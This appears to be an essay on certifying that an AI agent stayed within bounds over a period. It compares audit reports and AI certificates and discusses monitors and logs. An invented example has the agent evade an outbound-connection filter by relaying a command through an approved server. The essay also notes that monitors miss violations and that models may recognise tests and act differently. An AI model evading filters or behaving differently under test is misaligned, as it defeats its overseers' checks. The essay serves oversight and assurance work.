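# Certifying that an AI system stayed within defined bounds over a period of operation

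## What it means to certify behaviour over a period

A certificate of bounded behaviour is a signed statement that an AI system stayed within stated limits between two dates. Someone other than the organisation that runs the system signs it, and other people act on it without repeating the work behind it. The practice is modelled on financial auditing, in which an accountant examines a company's books, or its compliance with a rule, and signs an opinion for outsiders to use.

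Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. But executives of six AI companies have signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Such an assessment can cover everything a company does about safety. Certifying behaviour over a period is narrower and fits what Brundage and colleagues call verification, which means confirming whether one specific claim is true.

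### The system and its record

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions as well as producing text. Biometric Update's trade-press report *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* describes agents at work in companies as retrieving sensitive data, calling other programs and executing transactions with little human involvement. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, including all its outputs and actions. The record is the logs and other data that someone can later use to reconstruct what the agent did. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, lists its typical contents as the agent's actions, the tasks it delegated and the credentials it used, in logs that reveal tampering.

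A bound is a stated limit on what the system may output, do or cause, and a violation is an event outside that limit. A control is a measure the operator uses to keep the agent within a bound or to detect that it has left. Biometric Update summarises guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued in August 2026, most of which consists of controls: permissions no wider than the task needs, network access denied by default, tamper-proof logs, and the ability to halt an agent at once.

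A monitor is an automated check that reads runs and flags suspected violations. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that adds each event to the trace of the run as it happens, then evaluates every safety property against that trace. If the trace violates a property, the monitor pauses the agent, rolls back the action or escalates. If the verdict is "inconclusive", the monitor only advances a counter and the run continues, so a run can finish without being flagged even though the monitor never established that it satisfied every property.

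### Operator, examiner and relying party

The operator runs the AI system and makes the claim being examined. The examiner gathers evidence and signs the certificate. The relying party, who may be a customer, insurer, regulator or member of the public, acts on the certificate. Auditors call these roles the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended user, the terms used in XRB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2014), New Zealand's version of the international standard for assurance on matters other than accounts.

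The operator knows the most about what happened during the period, including which model ran, when an engineer changed a setting and which server lost its logs, but it also has an interest in a clean result. The US audit regulator's standard for compliance audits, PCAOB *AT Section 601*, requires the audited company to evaluate its own compliance and assert the result in writing before the auditor reports. The company may not base this assertion solely on the auditor's procedures, and if it refuses to make one, the auditor should ordinarily withdraw.

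An examiner knows only what the operator lets it see and what it can test for itself, which may not be much. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four, although under the evaluators' own voluntary standard 20 or more are often necessary. Reading six months of logs is different work from testing a new model, but the examiner still depends on the operator for time and access. US insurance supervisors are trying to limit a similar dependence. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) explains that the supervisors pair their draft questions about insurers' use of AI with requests for documents, so that they can corroborate what management tells them.

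The relying party sees the certificate and whatever is public. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an attestation as a claim that a counterparty can use "without trusting the issuer on its word". A signed certificate only partly meets this definition, because the relying party no longer has to take the operator's word but must still trust the examiner's competence and independence.

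### A running example

In this invented example, a company offers business customers an AI agent that does office work, such as reading documents, updating databases and sending files. From 1 January to 30 June 2026 (181 days, inclusive), the company logged 1,000,000 runs, or about 5,500 a day. The one bound it promises customers is that no action reaches a computer system outside an approved list.

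A run may contain dozens of actions, and a single action in one run is enough to break the bound. The million also includes only logged runs, so it doesn't show whether the agent made others that nobody logged.

### Date and period, past and future

A statement about a date and a statement about a period need different evidence, and auditors of outsourced services issue a different type of report for each. Under AUASB's *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organisation* (2022), the Australian text of the international standard, a type 1 report gives an opinion on the description and design of a company's controls as at a specified date. A type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a specified period, and describes the auditor's tests and their results. In the running example, an examiner who looked only at 30 June would have seen about half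 of one per cent of the runs. Under the AUASB standard, evidence that controls worked in earlier periods also does not justify testing them less in the current one.

The end date also matters because the examiner signs some time after it. Suppose the examiner signs on 15 August. A log found in July that shows a forbidden connection in May bears directly on the certificate, and PCAOB expects the auditor to look for such information up to the date of the report. A forbidden connection on 3 August is outside the period. The auditor has no duty to search for it, but must disclose it if they learn of it and silence would mislead the reader.

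A certificate of this kind describes past behaviour, but most people who want one are deciding about the future. Tests before release are meant to help with that decision. Researchers told NPR that such tests often cannot accurately predict how a system will behave in the real world, and evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it. A record of real work avoids part of this difficulty because it covers the behaviour in question, with no need to extrapolate from a laboratory, but it is still not a forecast. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as models, surrounding software and users change. They want findings to carry explicit conditions and to lapse when those conditions fail. If the invented company replaces its model on 1 July, a true statement about January to June stays true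 but gives a customer much less information about July.

### The three claims

An examiner in the running example could sign any of these statements:

1. The control claim: the operator's controls on outgoing connections worked throughout the period from 1 January to 30 June 2026.
2. The no-finding claim: the examiner applied the listed procedures to the record of that period and found no action that reached a system outside the approved list.
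3. The behaviour claim: no action reached a system outside the approved list in that period.

AT Section 601 has a close precedent for each. It treats a company's compliance with a requirement and the effectiveness of its internal control over compliance as separate subjects, and an auditor may examine either. It also provides for "agreed-upon procedures", in which the users of the report choose the checks and take responsibility for whether they are sufficient, while the auditor carries them out and lists the findings. The model report for this work includes the sentence "Had we performed additional procedures, other matters might have come to our attention". The opinion from a full examination of compliance is much stronger, stating that the company "complied, in all material respects, with the aforementioned requirements" for the year.

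The phrase "in all material respects" makes the auditor's opinion weaker than the behaviour claim. The PCAOB has the auditor weigh the nature and frequency of any breaches, so a company with a few trivial breaches can still receive a clean opinion. The bound in the example has no such allowance, so one forbidden connection among a million runs makes the behaviour claim false.

The examiner's level of assurance is separate from the content of the claim. With reasonable assurance, the examiner has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion that the claim is true in all material respects. With limited assurance, the examiner has done less work and states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the claim is false. Limited assurance is easy to confuse with a no-finding claim because both report an absence, but it is a conclusion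 about the claim from an examiner who chose the procedures and is responsible for that choice. A no-finding claim is a list of checks and results, and the PCAOB tells auditors not to attach the "nothing came to our attention" wording to such a list.

### Why working controls and a clean search leave the behaviour claim open

Suppose the invented company's main control is a filter that checks the destination of every outgoing connection against the approved list and blocks the rest. The filter works as designed on all 181 days. In April the agent sends a command to an approved server, which relays it to a machine outside the list. Every connection the filter examined was permitted, so the control claim is true even though the behaviour claim is false.

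The gap can be wider than that, because an auditor can call a control effective even if it doesn't work every time. AUASB allows this when the rate of deviations found is no higher than expected, and in the example one of those deviations may be the forbidden connection itself. More generally, ISCA's *Summary of conforming amendments SSA 315 (Revised 2021)*, from Singapore's accountancy body, states that internal control, however well it is designed and operated, can only reduce the risk of misstatement, because people make mistakes, collude, or override it.

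The inference also fails in the other direction, because a half-year without violations is poor proof that the filter was on throughout. Suppose the filter was off for nine days in March and, by luck, no run tried a forbidden address. The claim about behaviour would still be true, but the claim that the control was operating would be false. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, on audits of financial controls, likewise says that a material weakness in control may exist even when the accounts contain no material misstatement.

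A search can find no violation even when one occurred. If exactly one of the million runs contains a violation and the examiner reads 10,000 runs chosen at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that the sample misses the bad run and the examiner truthfully reports no finding. Reading every run with a monitor helps a great deal, but a monitor that flags 90 per cent of real violations (its recall) would still have a one in ten chance of missing this one. And if the violation happened on a server that had stopped logging, even a perfect reading of the record would not find it. Technical schemes have the same limit. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system that attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job, so the attestation does not cover an action that no sensor captured.

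Auditors can combine these gaps using PCAOB's division of the risk of a wrong opinion into inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. In the example, inherent risk is the chance that the agent would reach a forbidden system without any controls. Control risk is the chance that the filter and the monitor neither prevent this nor catch it in time, and detection risk is the chance that the examiner's own procedures then miss it. Evidence that the controls worked lowers control risk, and a thorough search lowers detection risk, so both support the behaviour claim, though neither proves it. PCAOB says that absolute assurance is unattainable and that later discovery of a material breach does not by itself show that the auditor worked badly. A relying party therefore has to accept that an examiner can do everything properly and still sign a false statement.

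### The decisions that rest on it

Insurers have a use for such a certificate because they are asked to cover systems that they "can't inspect, predict, or historically model", according to Nik Kairinos, chief executive of Raids AI, quoted in Mondaq's *Why Continuous Monitoring Will Define AI Insurance*. The article, written for insurers, expects operators without monitoring to bear a larger share of each loss, face tighter limits, or be refused a policy. Buyers and investors also want outside evidence for procurement and due diligence, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

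Insurers have already relied on a certificate in at least one coverage decision. According to *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), a press release from AIUC, the company behind the certificate, insurers cover the actions of ElevenLabs' voice agents based on a process that included more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. These simulations provide evidence about the controls under test, but not about what the agents did for customers in any given month. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* accordingly advises buyers to treat the report as evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls, and to check which agent the vendor put forward.

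In the running example, different relying parties need different claims. An insurer that covers many such operators can absorb an occasional violation, and may be able to set a price from the control claim and a history of losses. A bank about to give the agent access to its databases cares about the next six months, so it needs reason to think that the model, tasks and controls will stay much the same. The owner of a server outside the approved list, who suspects that the agent broke in during May, needs the behaviour claim, because a forecast would not help and a report on the filter would help little. The insurer and the bank would also choose the behaviour claim if they could have it. Which of the three claims can an examiner support for a service like this, and with what evidence?

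## What existing audit reports and AI certificates attest

Companies that sell AI services show customers several kinds of audit report and certificate, and it is hard to tell from the titles which of the three claims each one supports. A reader can find out by checking what was examined, the date or period covered, the evidence used, the statement the examiner signed, and what the examiner left out. A SOC 2 report contains all of this information, so it is a good document to practise on.

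### The parts of a SOC 2 report

In a System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on the controls of a company that runs systems or holds data for others. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, and licensed independent accountants apply them (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and the company selects which of these apply.

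METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do on their own, has published such a report about the platform where it runs its tests. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is a Type 1 report, which covers the design of controls as of 1 August 2025, and it deals only with security. The auditor, Insight Assurance, signed it on 16 December, 137 days after that date.

The auditor concludes that METR's description presents the platform as METR had designed and implemented it on 1 August. The auditor also concludes that the controls "were suitably designed as of August 1, 2025" to give reasonable assurance that METR would meet its security commitments, provided that METR's controls operated effectively on that date and that Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts the platform, applied the controls that METR's design assumes. The auditor gives no opinion on whether either condition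 held. In the running example, the equivalent opinion would be weaker than the control claim. The auditor would conclude only that the company had a filter on outgoing connections on 30 June, and that a filter of this design would keep the agent within the approved list if it worked.

Next, in management's assertion, METR's managers confirm the same two points "to the best of our knowledge and belief", dated the same day as the auditor's signature. METR is also responsible for identifying the risks, selecting the criteria and stating the controls. The auditor assesses whether the controls suit the criteria, but starts from the operator's account of what could go wrong. If the invented company never considered that an approved server might relay a command elsewhere, its description would probably include no control against it.

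The system description defines what the audit covers. METR's description includes its production platform but leaves out developers' sandboxes and non-production accounts. It also leaves out AWS's hosting services, so the auditor did not examine the physical security of the data centres or the destruction of old equipment. METR reviews AWS's own SOC 2 report every year, and a reader who cares about the data centres would have to do the same. An operator that rents its AI model from another company could leave out that supplier in the same way, and the reader would then need a separate report on the supplier.

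A SOC 2 report may also be based on the assumption that the customer runs certain controls. METR's controls don't require its users to run any, but the invented company might assume that each customer will promptly tell it when to remove a server from the approved list. If a customer forgot, the agent could reach a server that should have been off limits, and this would not make the auditor's opinion false.

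The last part of METR's document lists the controls under each criterion, including quarterly reviews of access rights, a yearly review of firewall rules, intrusion detection and a log management tool. These are ordinary controls for a software company, and none refers to the actions of an AI model under test, although the platform exists to run such models in sealed-off environments. METR also describes logs that record the source address, destination address, user name and time. An examiner checking outgoing connections would want this data, but the auditor does not report searching it.

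The auditor's opinion covers only the design of controls as of one date, but two sentences in the document could mislead a hurried reader. In one, METR writes that no significant incident has affected its services since the date of the report. This resembles a claim about behaviour, but it is METR's own statement and concerns the months after the date covered by the opinion. The other introduces the list of controls and contains the phrase "throughout the period August 1, 2025", which looks like wording carried over from a Type 2 report.

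The auditor also restricts use of the report to METR's management, users and business partners, prospective users, and regulators, among others, provided they understand the service and the limits of internal control. Anyone can read the report on METR's website, but the auditor intended it only for these parties.

### What a Type 2 report adds

A Type 2 report adds the results of the auditor's tests over a period, including any exceptions, which are cases where a test showed that a control had not worked as described. If the invented company's filter was off for nine days in March, a good Type 2 report would list this as an exception, with its effect and management's response. An auditor can still give a clean opinion when there are a few exceptions, so the reader has to read the test results as well as the opinion.

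KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a guide for companies that rely on these reports, recommends checking what the auditor tested, how, and on what evidence. KPMG is wary of reports in which the auditor mostly asked staff whether a control worked, without inspecting or observing it. It also warns against the "test of one", in which the auditor draws a conclusion about the whole period from a single instance. Inspecting one security alert proves that the alerting tool was in use, but not that staff consistently resolved alerts over the period. Likewise, an auditor who looked at the invented company's filter settings on only one day in June would have done the work for a Type 1 report, even if the report were labelled Type 2.

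If people can switch a setting off, an auditor needs evidence from the days between inspections. KPMG gives the example of a rule that protects a company's source code from unapproved changes. A weak auditor confirms that the rule is on, while a stronger one finds out whether the company could have detected someone turning it off. Similarly, an automated tool can confirm that encryption is on for every database it monitors, but someone still has to establish that the tool monitors every relevant database. For an AI agent, someone would have to establish that every server the agent runs on sends its connections through the filter.

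KPMG sells audits and has a commercial interest in casting doubt on cheaper competitors, but readers can check these points in any Type 2 report. The concern also appears in the profession's own publications. The Journal of Accountancy (2026) introduced a podcast on SOC reports by noting that technology vendors had brought some efficiencies and also promises of "fast and easy" reports. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' audits. The guidance was issued because firms now perform more SOC 2 work. KPMG adds that an auditor with a business relationship to a vendor of compliance software may face undue influence or self-interest. These warnings are evidence of pressure on quality, but they do not show how often a clean report is wrong.

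At most, a Type 2 report supports the control claim for the controls it lists, over the period it states. The auditor chooses tests that show whether those controls worked (a later section on audit sampling covers how many instances to test). The auditor has no reason to search the record for forbidden connections unless a listed control consists of that search.

### What the AICPA has issued on AI

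The current SOC 2 criteria date from 2017. In 2022 the AICPA updated the accompanying guidance, known as points of focus, but left the criteria unchanged (EY, 2022). METR's auditor used this version. The AICPA proposed new criteria on 28 October 2026, according to the news list on its *Audit & Assurance* page, but has not adopted them. Comments are open until 15 January 2027 (*AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026).

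The AICPA's list for April to October 2026 contains no finished SOC 2 criteria specific to AI. It includes guidance on AI from 13 October, but only for financial reporting and the auditing of accounts. An operator can still include an agent in a SOC 2 report without new criteria. KPMG's outline of a training session lists places where AI may already matter, including management's description of the system, the risk assessment, and the monitoring of model reliability and data quality. The invented company could describe its agent as part of the service and list the filter among its controls, and an auditor could test the filter like any other control.

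On 18 October the AICPA also announced an offering with AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, AIUC's certificate for agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. How much the offering adds to SOC 2 about an agent's behaviour depends on AIUC-1.

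### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

AIUC-1 applies to individual agents and has more than 50 controls in six areas. Schellman (2026), the first audit firm authorised to work with it, lists these areas as security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. An audit firm collects evidence about the controls, while AIUC runs thousands of adversarial scenarios against the agent and issues the certificate. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

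Sensiba (2026), another audit firm, states that the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs. Of these, only the logs come from the agent's actual work. Reading a few entries to confirm that logging is on tests a control, while searching six months of entries for forbidden connections could support a no-finding claim. Sensiba promises "independent evidence of how their agents behave in practice" but doesn't specify how much of the log its auditors read or which violations they look for.

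The quarterly tests are stronger evidence than a single test before release because they can catch a safeguard that has weakened since the last round. In the running example, AIUC would test the agent about twice between January and June. Even if each round contained 5,000 attacks, all 10,000 would be separate from the million runs the agent carried out for customers, so they would be evidence about the safeguards but not about what the agent did in those runs.

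Press releases can blur this difference. Schellman carried out the AIUC-1 certification of Fieldguide, which sells an AI platform to audit and advisory firms. In its announcement, Fieldguide (2026) writes that the certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in its customers' work. This is worded as a behaviour claim, but it gives no period and no bound that an event could break. The evidence behind an AIUC-1 certificate can show that auditors examined the safeguards and that the agent coped with attacks on certain dates. A customer who wants the stronger statement would have to ask for the dates, the bound and the share of real runs examined.

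The reader of a certificate also needs to know who chose what was tested and who gains from a pass. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, along with its tools, data flows and deployment context. The vendor also picks its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. The article compares this to credit rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that losses on a certified agent would fall on their own insurance business. This gives AIUC an incentive to test carefully, but only for losses that lead to a claim. The insurer would lose nothing if an agent read a stranger's server and the victim never found out.

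### ISO/IEC 42001 and the Copilot certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, reviews and responsibilities through which an organisation manages its AI. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes a companion standard that sets requirements for certifying bodies, including the competence, impartiality and methods of their auditors.

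Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, first received ISO/IEC 42001 certification in March 2025, and an independent auditor renewed it in 2026. The auditor recorded no non-conformities, or failures to meet the standard's requirements, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test*. The requirements cover matters such as governance, risk assessment, human oversight and supplier management. An auditor could therefore record no non-conformities in a year when Copilot gave many bad answers, provided Microsoft had the required processes for finding and handling those answers.

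Between the two audits, Microsoft also made GPT-5 the default model, added Anthropic's Claude models as an option, and brought Copilot Studio under the same management system, which raised the number of AI systems covered from two to three. These changes do not undermine the certificate, because it covers the management system rather than any particular model's behaviour. A management system should be able to accommodate a new model, and Help Net Security reports that outside model suppliers go through security and privacy reviews before Microsoft integrates their models. If the invented company replaced its agent's model in April, its ISO certificate could likewise continue without a break.

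Such a certificate therefore supports part of the control claim. It gives a reason to think that someone at Microsoft is responsible for the risks and reviews them, but it does not establish that a particular technical control, such as a filter on outgoing connections, worked every day of a period.

### BSI's test of language-model applications

The British Standards Institution (BSI) launched three AI assessments on 14 October 2026, one of which tests an application's outputs. According to Biometric Update, this test covers chatbots, summarising tools and systems that answer questions from a company's documents. BSI can measure the correctness, factual consistency, relevance and toxicity of answers, and the quality of summaries. It tests the finished application, including the operator's data, prompts and safeguards, so the results are more informative about the product in use than a test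 of the underlying model would be.

The customer receives an evaluation of the results, with strengths and areas for improvement. Unlike a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, this evaluation provides evidence about outputs, but those outputs come from a test. If a chatbot answers 98 per cent of the test questions correctly, the result measures its performance on those questions. That result fits none of the three claims, because it concerns neither the operator's controls over a period nor the record of what the chatbot told customers. The evaluation would also be of limited use for the running example, where the bound concerns actions on other computers, because the listed measures all concern text.

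BSI's other two schemes come closer to the control claim. In its risk management assessment, BSI examines how well a company identifies and manages the risks of a specific product, then issues a certificate that refers to the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and the standard ISO/IEC 23894. The third scheme is a pilot for high-risk biometric systems. The pilot follows a procedure in the EU AI Act, but it only prepares companies for the formal assessment until BSI gains the necessary official designation. PwC UK (2025) similarly distinguishes formal assurance over AI controls, which is part of its "Assurance for AI" service, from its work testing and validating AI tools.

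### The "AI Governance Verified" draft

*AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) is the document closest in form to a certificate covering a period. It proposes a signed data object that records how well an organisation governed its AI between two dates. Joel Hillier of Certisyn, Inc. submitted it as an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Individuals may submit such drafts, and this one has no formal standing in the IETF's standards process. The August 2026 version expires on 13 February 2027.

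Hillier defines the attestation period as the "contiguous time interval" covered by the object's assertion of conformance, and requires a start and end timestamp in every object. The organisation makes claims in eight areas, including its inventory of AI systems, access control, logging and incident response. An independent issuer checks these claims against evidence. For example, the issuer compares the organisation's declared list of AI systems with network data showing which AI services its computers contacted.

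Each area receives one of three levels, each with a minimum period:

- Documented (3 consecutive months): policies exist, the organisation keeps an inventory, and a named owner is accountable.
- Operational (6 months): the organisation also uses its controls, collects data from them, holds reviews and handles exceptions.
- Adversarial-ready (12 months): governance also withstands hostile conditions such as attempts to manipulate the AI through its inputs or to extract data through it.

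The overall level defaults to the lowest level among the eight areas. The fictional company's period, from January to June, is long enough for the Operational level but not for Adversarial-ready.

A longer minimum period makes the certificate better evidence that the controls worked, because they had more time to fail visibly. The certificate is still about the controls, and Hillier writes that the standard "does not address the correctness or safety of the AI Systems being governed". An organisation could therefore receive the attestation after a known violation. To assess incident response, the issuer compares the organisation's stated procedures with its incident register, so a forbidden connection in May that staff logged, escalated and repaired would be evidence that the procedures worked.

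The draft also relies on cryptography to show that the object has not been altered, which can be mistaken for proof that its conclusion is correct. The issuer computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the object, and publishes it where no single private operator should be able to erase it. Anyone can later check whether the object has changed since then. If the logs were missing a server when the issuer read them, the object would still pass this check, even though its conclusion was drawn from incomplete logs. Hillier also requires that the same claims and evidence always produce the same result. This would help an outsider repeat the assessment, but the draft leaves the scoring method out of its scope, so an outsider could not work out the result from the draft and the evidence alone.

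### Does any of them make the behaviour claim?

The table sets the documents side by side.

| Document | Subject matter | Date or period | Evidence | Claim supported | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 (METR) | Design of security controls on a test platform | 1 August 2025 | The system description and the design of the listed controls | Less than the control claim: design only | Operation of the controls, AWS's services, non-production systems |
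| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design and operation of listed controls | A stated period | The auditor's tests, with exceptions | Control claim, for the listed controls | Systems outside the description, suppliers excluded from scope, controls assumed of customers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | The AI management system | Annual audit in 2025 and 2026 | Audit of governance, risk assessment, oversight and supplier management | Part of the control claim | What Copilot wrote or did |
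| AIUC-1 | An agent the vendor selects, and its safeguards | Annual audit and quarterly tests | Code, configuration, logs and adversarial tests | Control claim, mainly around the test dates | Other agents, and any real runs the auditor did not read |
| BSI test of language-model applications | Outputs of a finished application | Time of the test | Measured correctness, consistency, relevance, toxicity and summary quality | None of the three: a test result | Answers given to real users |
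| BSI risk management assessment | Management of one product's risks | Time of the assessment | Assessment based on two risk management frameworks | Part of the control claim | Legally required conformity assessment, the product's behaviour over a period |
| "AI Governance Verified" draft | Governance of AI in eight areas | At least 3, 6 or 12 months | The organisation's claims compared with policies, registers and system data | Control claim, for governance | Correctness and safety of the AI systems |

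None of these documents supports the behaviour claim. To sign that claim, an examiner would need a bound that a single event can break and evidence from every run in the period. SOC 2 Type 2 and Hillier's draft cover a period, but they are about controls. AIUC-1 and BSI's test of applications cover what an AI system does, but mostly in tests that the examiner set up. A no-finding claim would list the searches made across the period's runs and their results, which none of these documents does.

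A relying party can still combine audit reports and AI certificates. For the invented company, a Type 2 report covering January to June could show that the filter operated, and AIUC-1 tests from the same months could show that the agent resisted attempts to get around it. Together they would be stronger evidence against a violation than either alone, but both could be accurate and still fail to reveal the command relayed through an approved server in April.

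Hillier's draft contains one rule that resembles the bound in the example. When an organisation at the Adversarial-ready level tests an AI system under reduced safeguards, it must verify in real time that outgoing connections stay within a declared list. It must also check any action that would reach outside infrastructure against the test's authorised scope before the action takes effect, and report an escape as an incident. A reader with a log of connections could decide whether each one was permitted. But the rule applies only to test environments, not to the agent's daily work for customers.

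## Writing bounds whose violation can be recognised

The behaviour claim is universal, meaning that it covers every action the agent took between January and June, so a single counterexample refutes it. An examiner could also prove it, at least in principle, by checking that each action was permitted, because the period has ended and the number of actions is finite.

### Can anyone prove a negative?

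People often say that nobody can prove a negative. The philosopher Pogge (2012) calls this expression confusing and thinks it usually refers to negative general propositions. The statement "No violation occurred" is a proposition of this kind.

In *You Can Prove a Negative*, Hales (2005) answers the saying that you can't with a short valid argument. If unicorns had existed, there would be evidence in the fossil record. There is none, so unicorns never existed. A critic can dispute the premises, but the conclusion follows from them. Hales also considers a weaker reading of the saying, that a search can never make a negative certain, because a believer in Bigfoot can always reply that the creature is hiding in the next stand of trees. Hales accepts this, but points out that inductive arguments don't give certainty about positive claims either.

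The examiner's argument has the same form as the argument that unicorns don't exist. If the agent had contacted a forbidden system, the log would contain an entry showing it. The log contains no such entry, so the agent contacted none. Unlike someone looking for Bigfoot, the examiner can finish the search, because the log for January to June has a finite number of entries.

American courts accept this kind of inference as evidence. Richard De Georgia was convicted of driving a stolen Hertz car from New York to Arizona. He had confessed, but the prosecution needed other evidence that the car was stolen. Hertz's security manager had searched the company's computer and found no rental of the car after a customer returned it on 30 June 1968. Judge Hamley (1969), in *United States of America, Appellee, v. Richard Allen De Georgia, Appellant*, upheld the use of this evidence. He reasoned that if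 a company's records are designed to include every transaction of some kind, the absence of an entry between two dates gives assurance that no such transaction occurred. The alternative was to bring every rental contract to court and question every employee who might have rented out the car. Judge Ely agreed with the result, but warned that the accuracy of such records must be "not merely probable, but highly probable".

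*Rule 803* of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains a similar provision, which applies if the business regularly kept a record for matters of that kind and nothing suggests that the record is untrustworthy. For public records, the U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence* allows a written certification that a diligent search found nothing. A court may admit this certification, which is close to a no-finding claim, to prove that something did not occur. These rules only determine what a court may hear, so a jury can still decide that the record was incomplete.

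Database designers make the same inference. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) gives the example of a user who finds no entry in an airline database for a flight between Vancouver and Toulouse and concludes that the flight doesn't exist. Reiter calls this the closed world assumption, and stresses that it presumes total knowledge of the domain. The assumption is easier to defend for a timetable than for an agent's log, because an airline decides which flights exist and lists them, while an agent can act without any software recording it.

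An examiner who wants to prove the behaviour claim by going through the record therefore needs three conditions to hold:

1. The record contains every event in the period that could have broken the bound.
2. The record contains the information needed to recognise a violation.
3. The examiner judges each event correctly.

If all three conditions hold and the examiner finds no violation, the behaviour claim follows logically. In practice the examiner has evidence for the conditions but not proof, so the claim is only as certain as they are. Later sections cover missing records and monitors' errors of judgement. Whether the record contains enough information to recognise a violation depends largely on the wording of the bound.

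In April, an approved server relayed a command from the agent to a system outside the list. The company's log contains the destination address of every connection the agent opened, which is enough to check the bound "the agent opens no connection to an address outside the list". Checking the bound "no action reaches a system outside the list" would also require the approved server's own log, because only that log would show the relay. The company can either adopt the narrower wording or collect logs from the approved servers as well.

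### Safety properties and liveness properties

Computer scientists have a precise way to describe bounds that an observer can see broken. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, build on a distinction that Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977. They treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ, and a property as a set of such sequences. (If a program stops, its last state repeats for ever.) A property P is a safety property if this condition holds:

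*For every σ outside P, there is a point i such that, for every continuation β, the sequence σᵢβ is also outside P.*

Here σᵢ is the first i states of σ. Under this definition, a violation can be seen in a finite stretch of behaviour, at a point an observer can identify, and nothing later can undo it. "Safety" is a technical term here, so a violation need not be dangerous. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is the rule that a system serves requests in the order they arrive. The system breaks this rule as soon as it serves a later request before an earlier one.

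A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the system eventually serves every request. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite stretch of behaviour α has some continuation β such that αβ is in P, so no finite stretch can violate it. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so an operator can split a mixed promise into a liveness part and a safety part whose violation a log can show.

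Suppose the invented company promises that its agent will eventually answer every customer. A request from February that is still unanswered on 30 June doesn't break this promise, because the answer could come in July. If the company promises an answer within 24 hours, the bound becomes a safety property, and the February request broke it after one day. The company must also decide how to treat requests that arrive on 30 June, whose deadline falls on 1 July. The certificate could cover every deadline that fell within the period.

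### What a monitor can decide and what an examiner can decide

Runtime verification is the field of building monitors that check a program while it runs. Roughly, a property is monitorable if watching the program can lead to a verdict on it. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) explains that the requirement to acknowledge every request is not monitorable, because the program could still satisfy or violate it after any behaviour observed so far. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) uses the term "ugly prefix" for a stretch of behaviour after which no verdict can ever be reached.

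Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, point out that a monitor can detect the violation of a safety property but in general can't establish that the program satisfies it, because the program is still running and might violate it at the next step. An examiner who works after the end date can reach a positive verdict as well as a negative one, because once the last action of 30 June is in the log, the system can't act again within the period.

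Calling a bound "monitorable" is imprecise. Aceto and colleagues found no generally accepted definition of the term and report serious errors in frequently cited ones. They propose a scale of guarantees. The weakest is that a monitor never gives a wrong verdict, though it may never give one at all. A stronger guarantee is that the monitor detects every violation. An examiner needs this stronger guarantee to conclude that no violation occurred because none was reported, so an operator should state which guarantee its checks provide for each bound.

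Damage to the log affects some bounds more than others. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) models four ways a stream of events can degrade before it reaches a monitor: events can disappear, arrive out of order, change, or appear twice. In the running example, an examiner can check each connection against the approved list even if the entries are out of order or duplicated. To check a rule such as "the agent sends nothing over the network after it has read a payroll file", the examiner needs to know the order of the entries. Order doesn't affect the total for a spending limit, but a duplicated entry inflates it. An operator can use this kind of analysis to decide which faults its logging system most needs to prevent.

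### Bounds that concern many runs together

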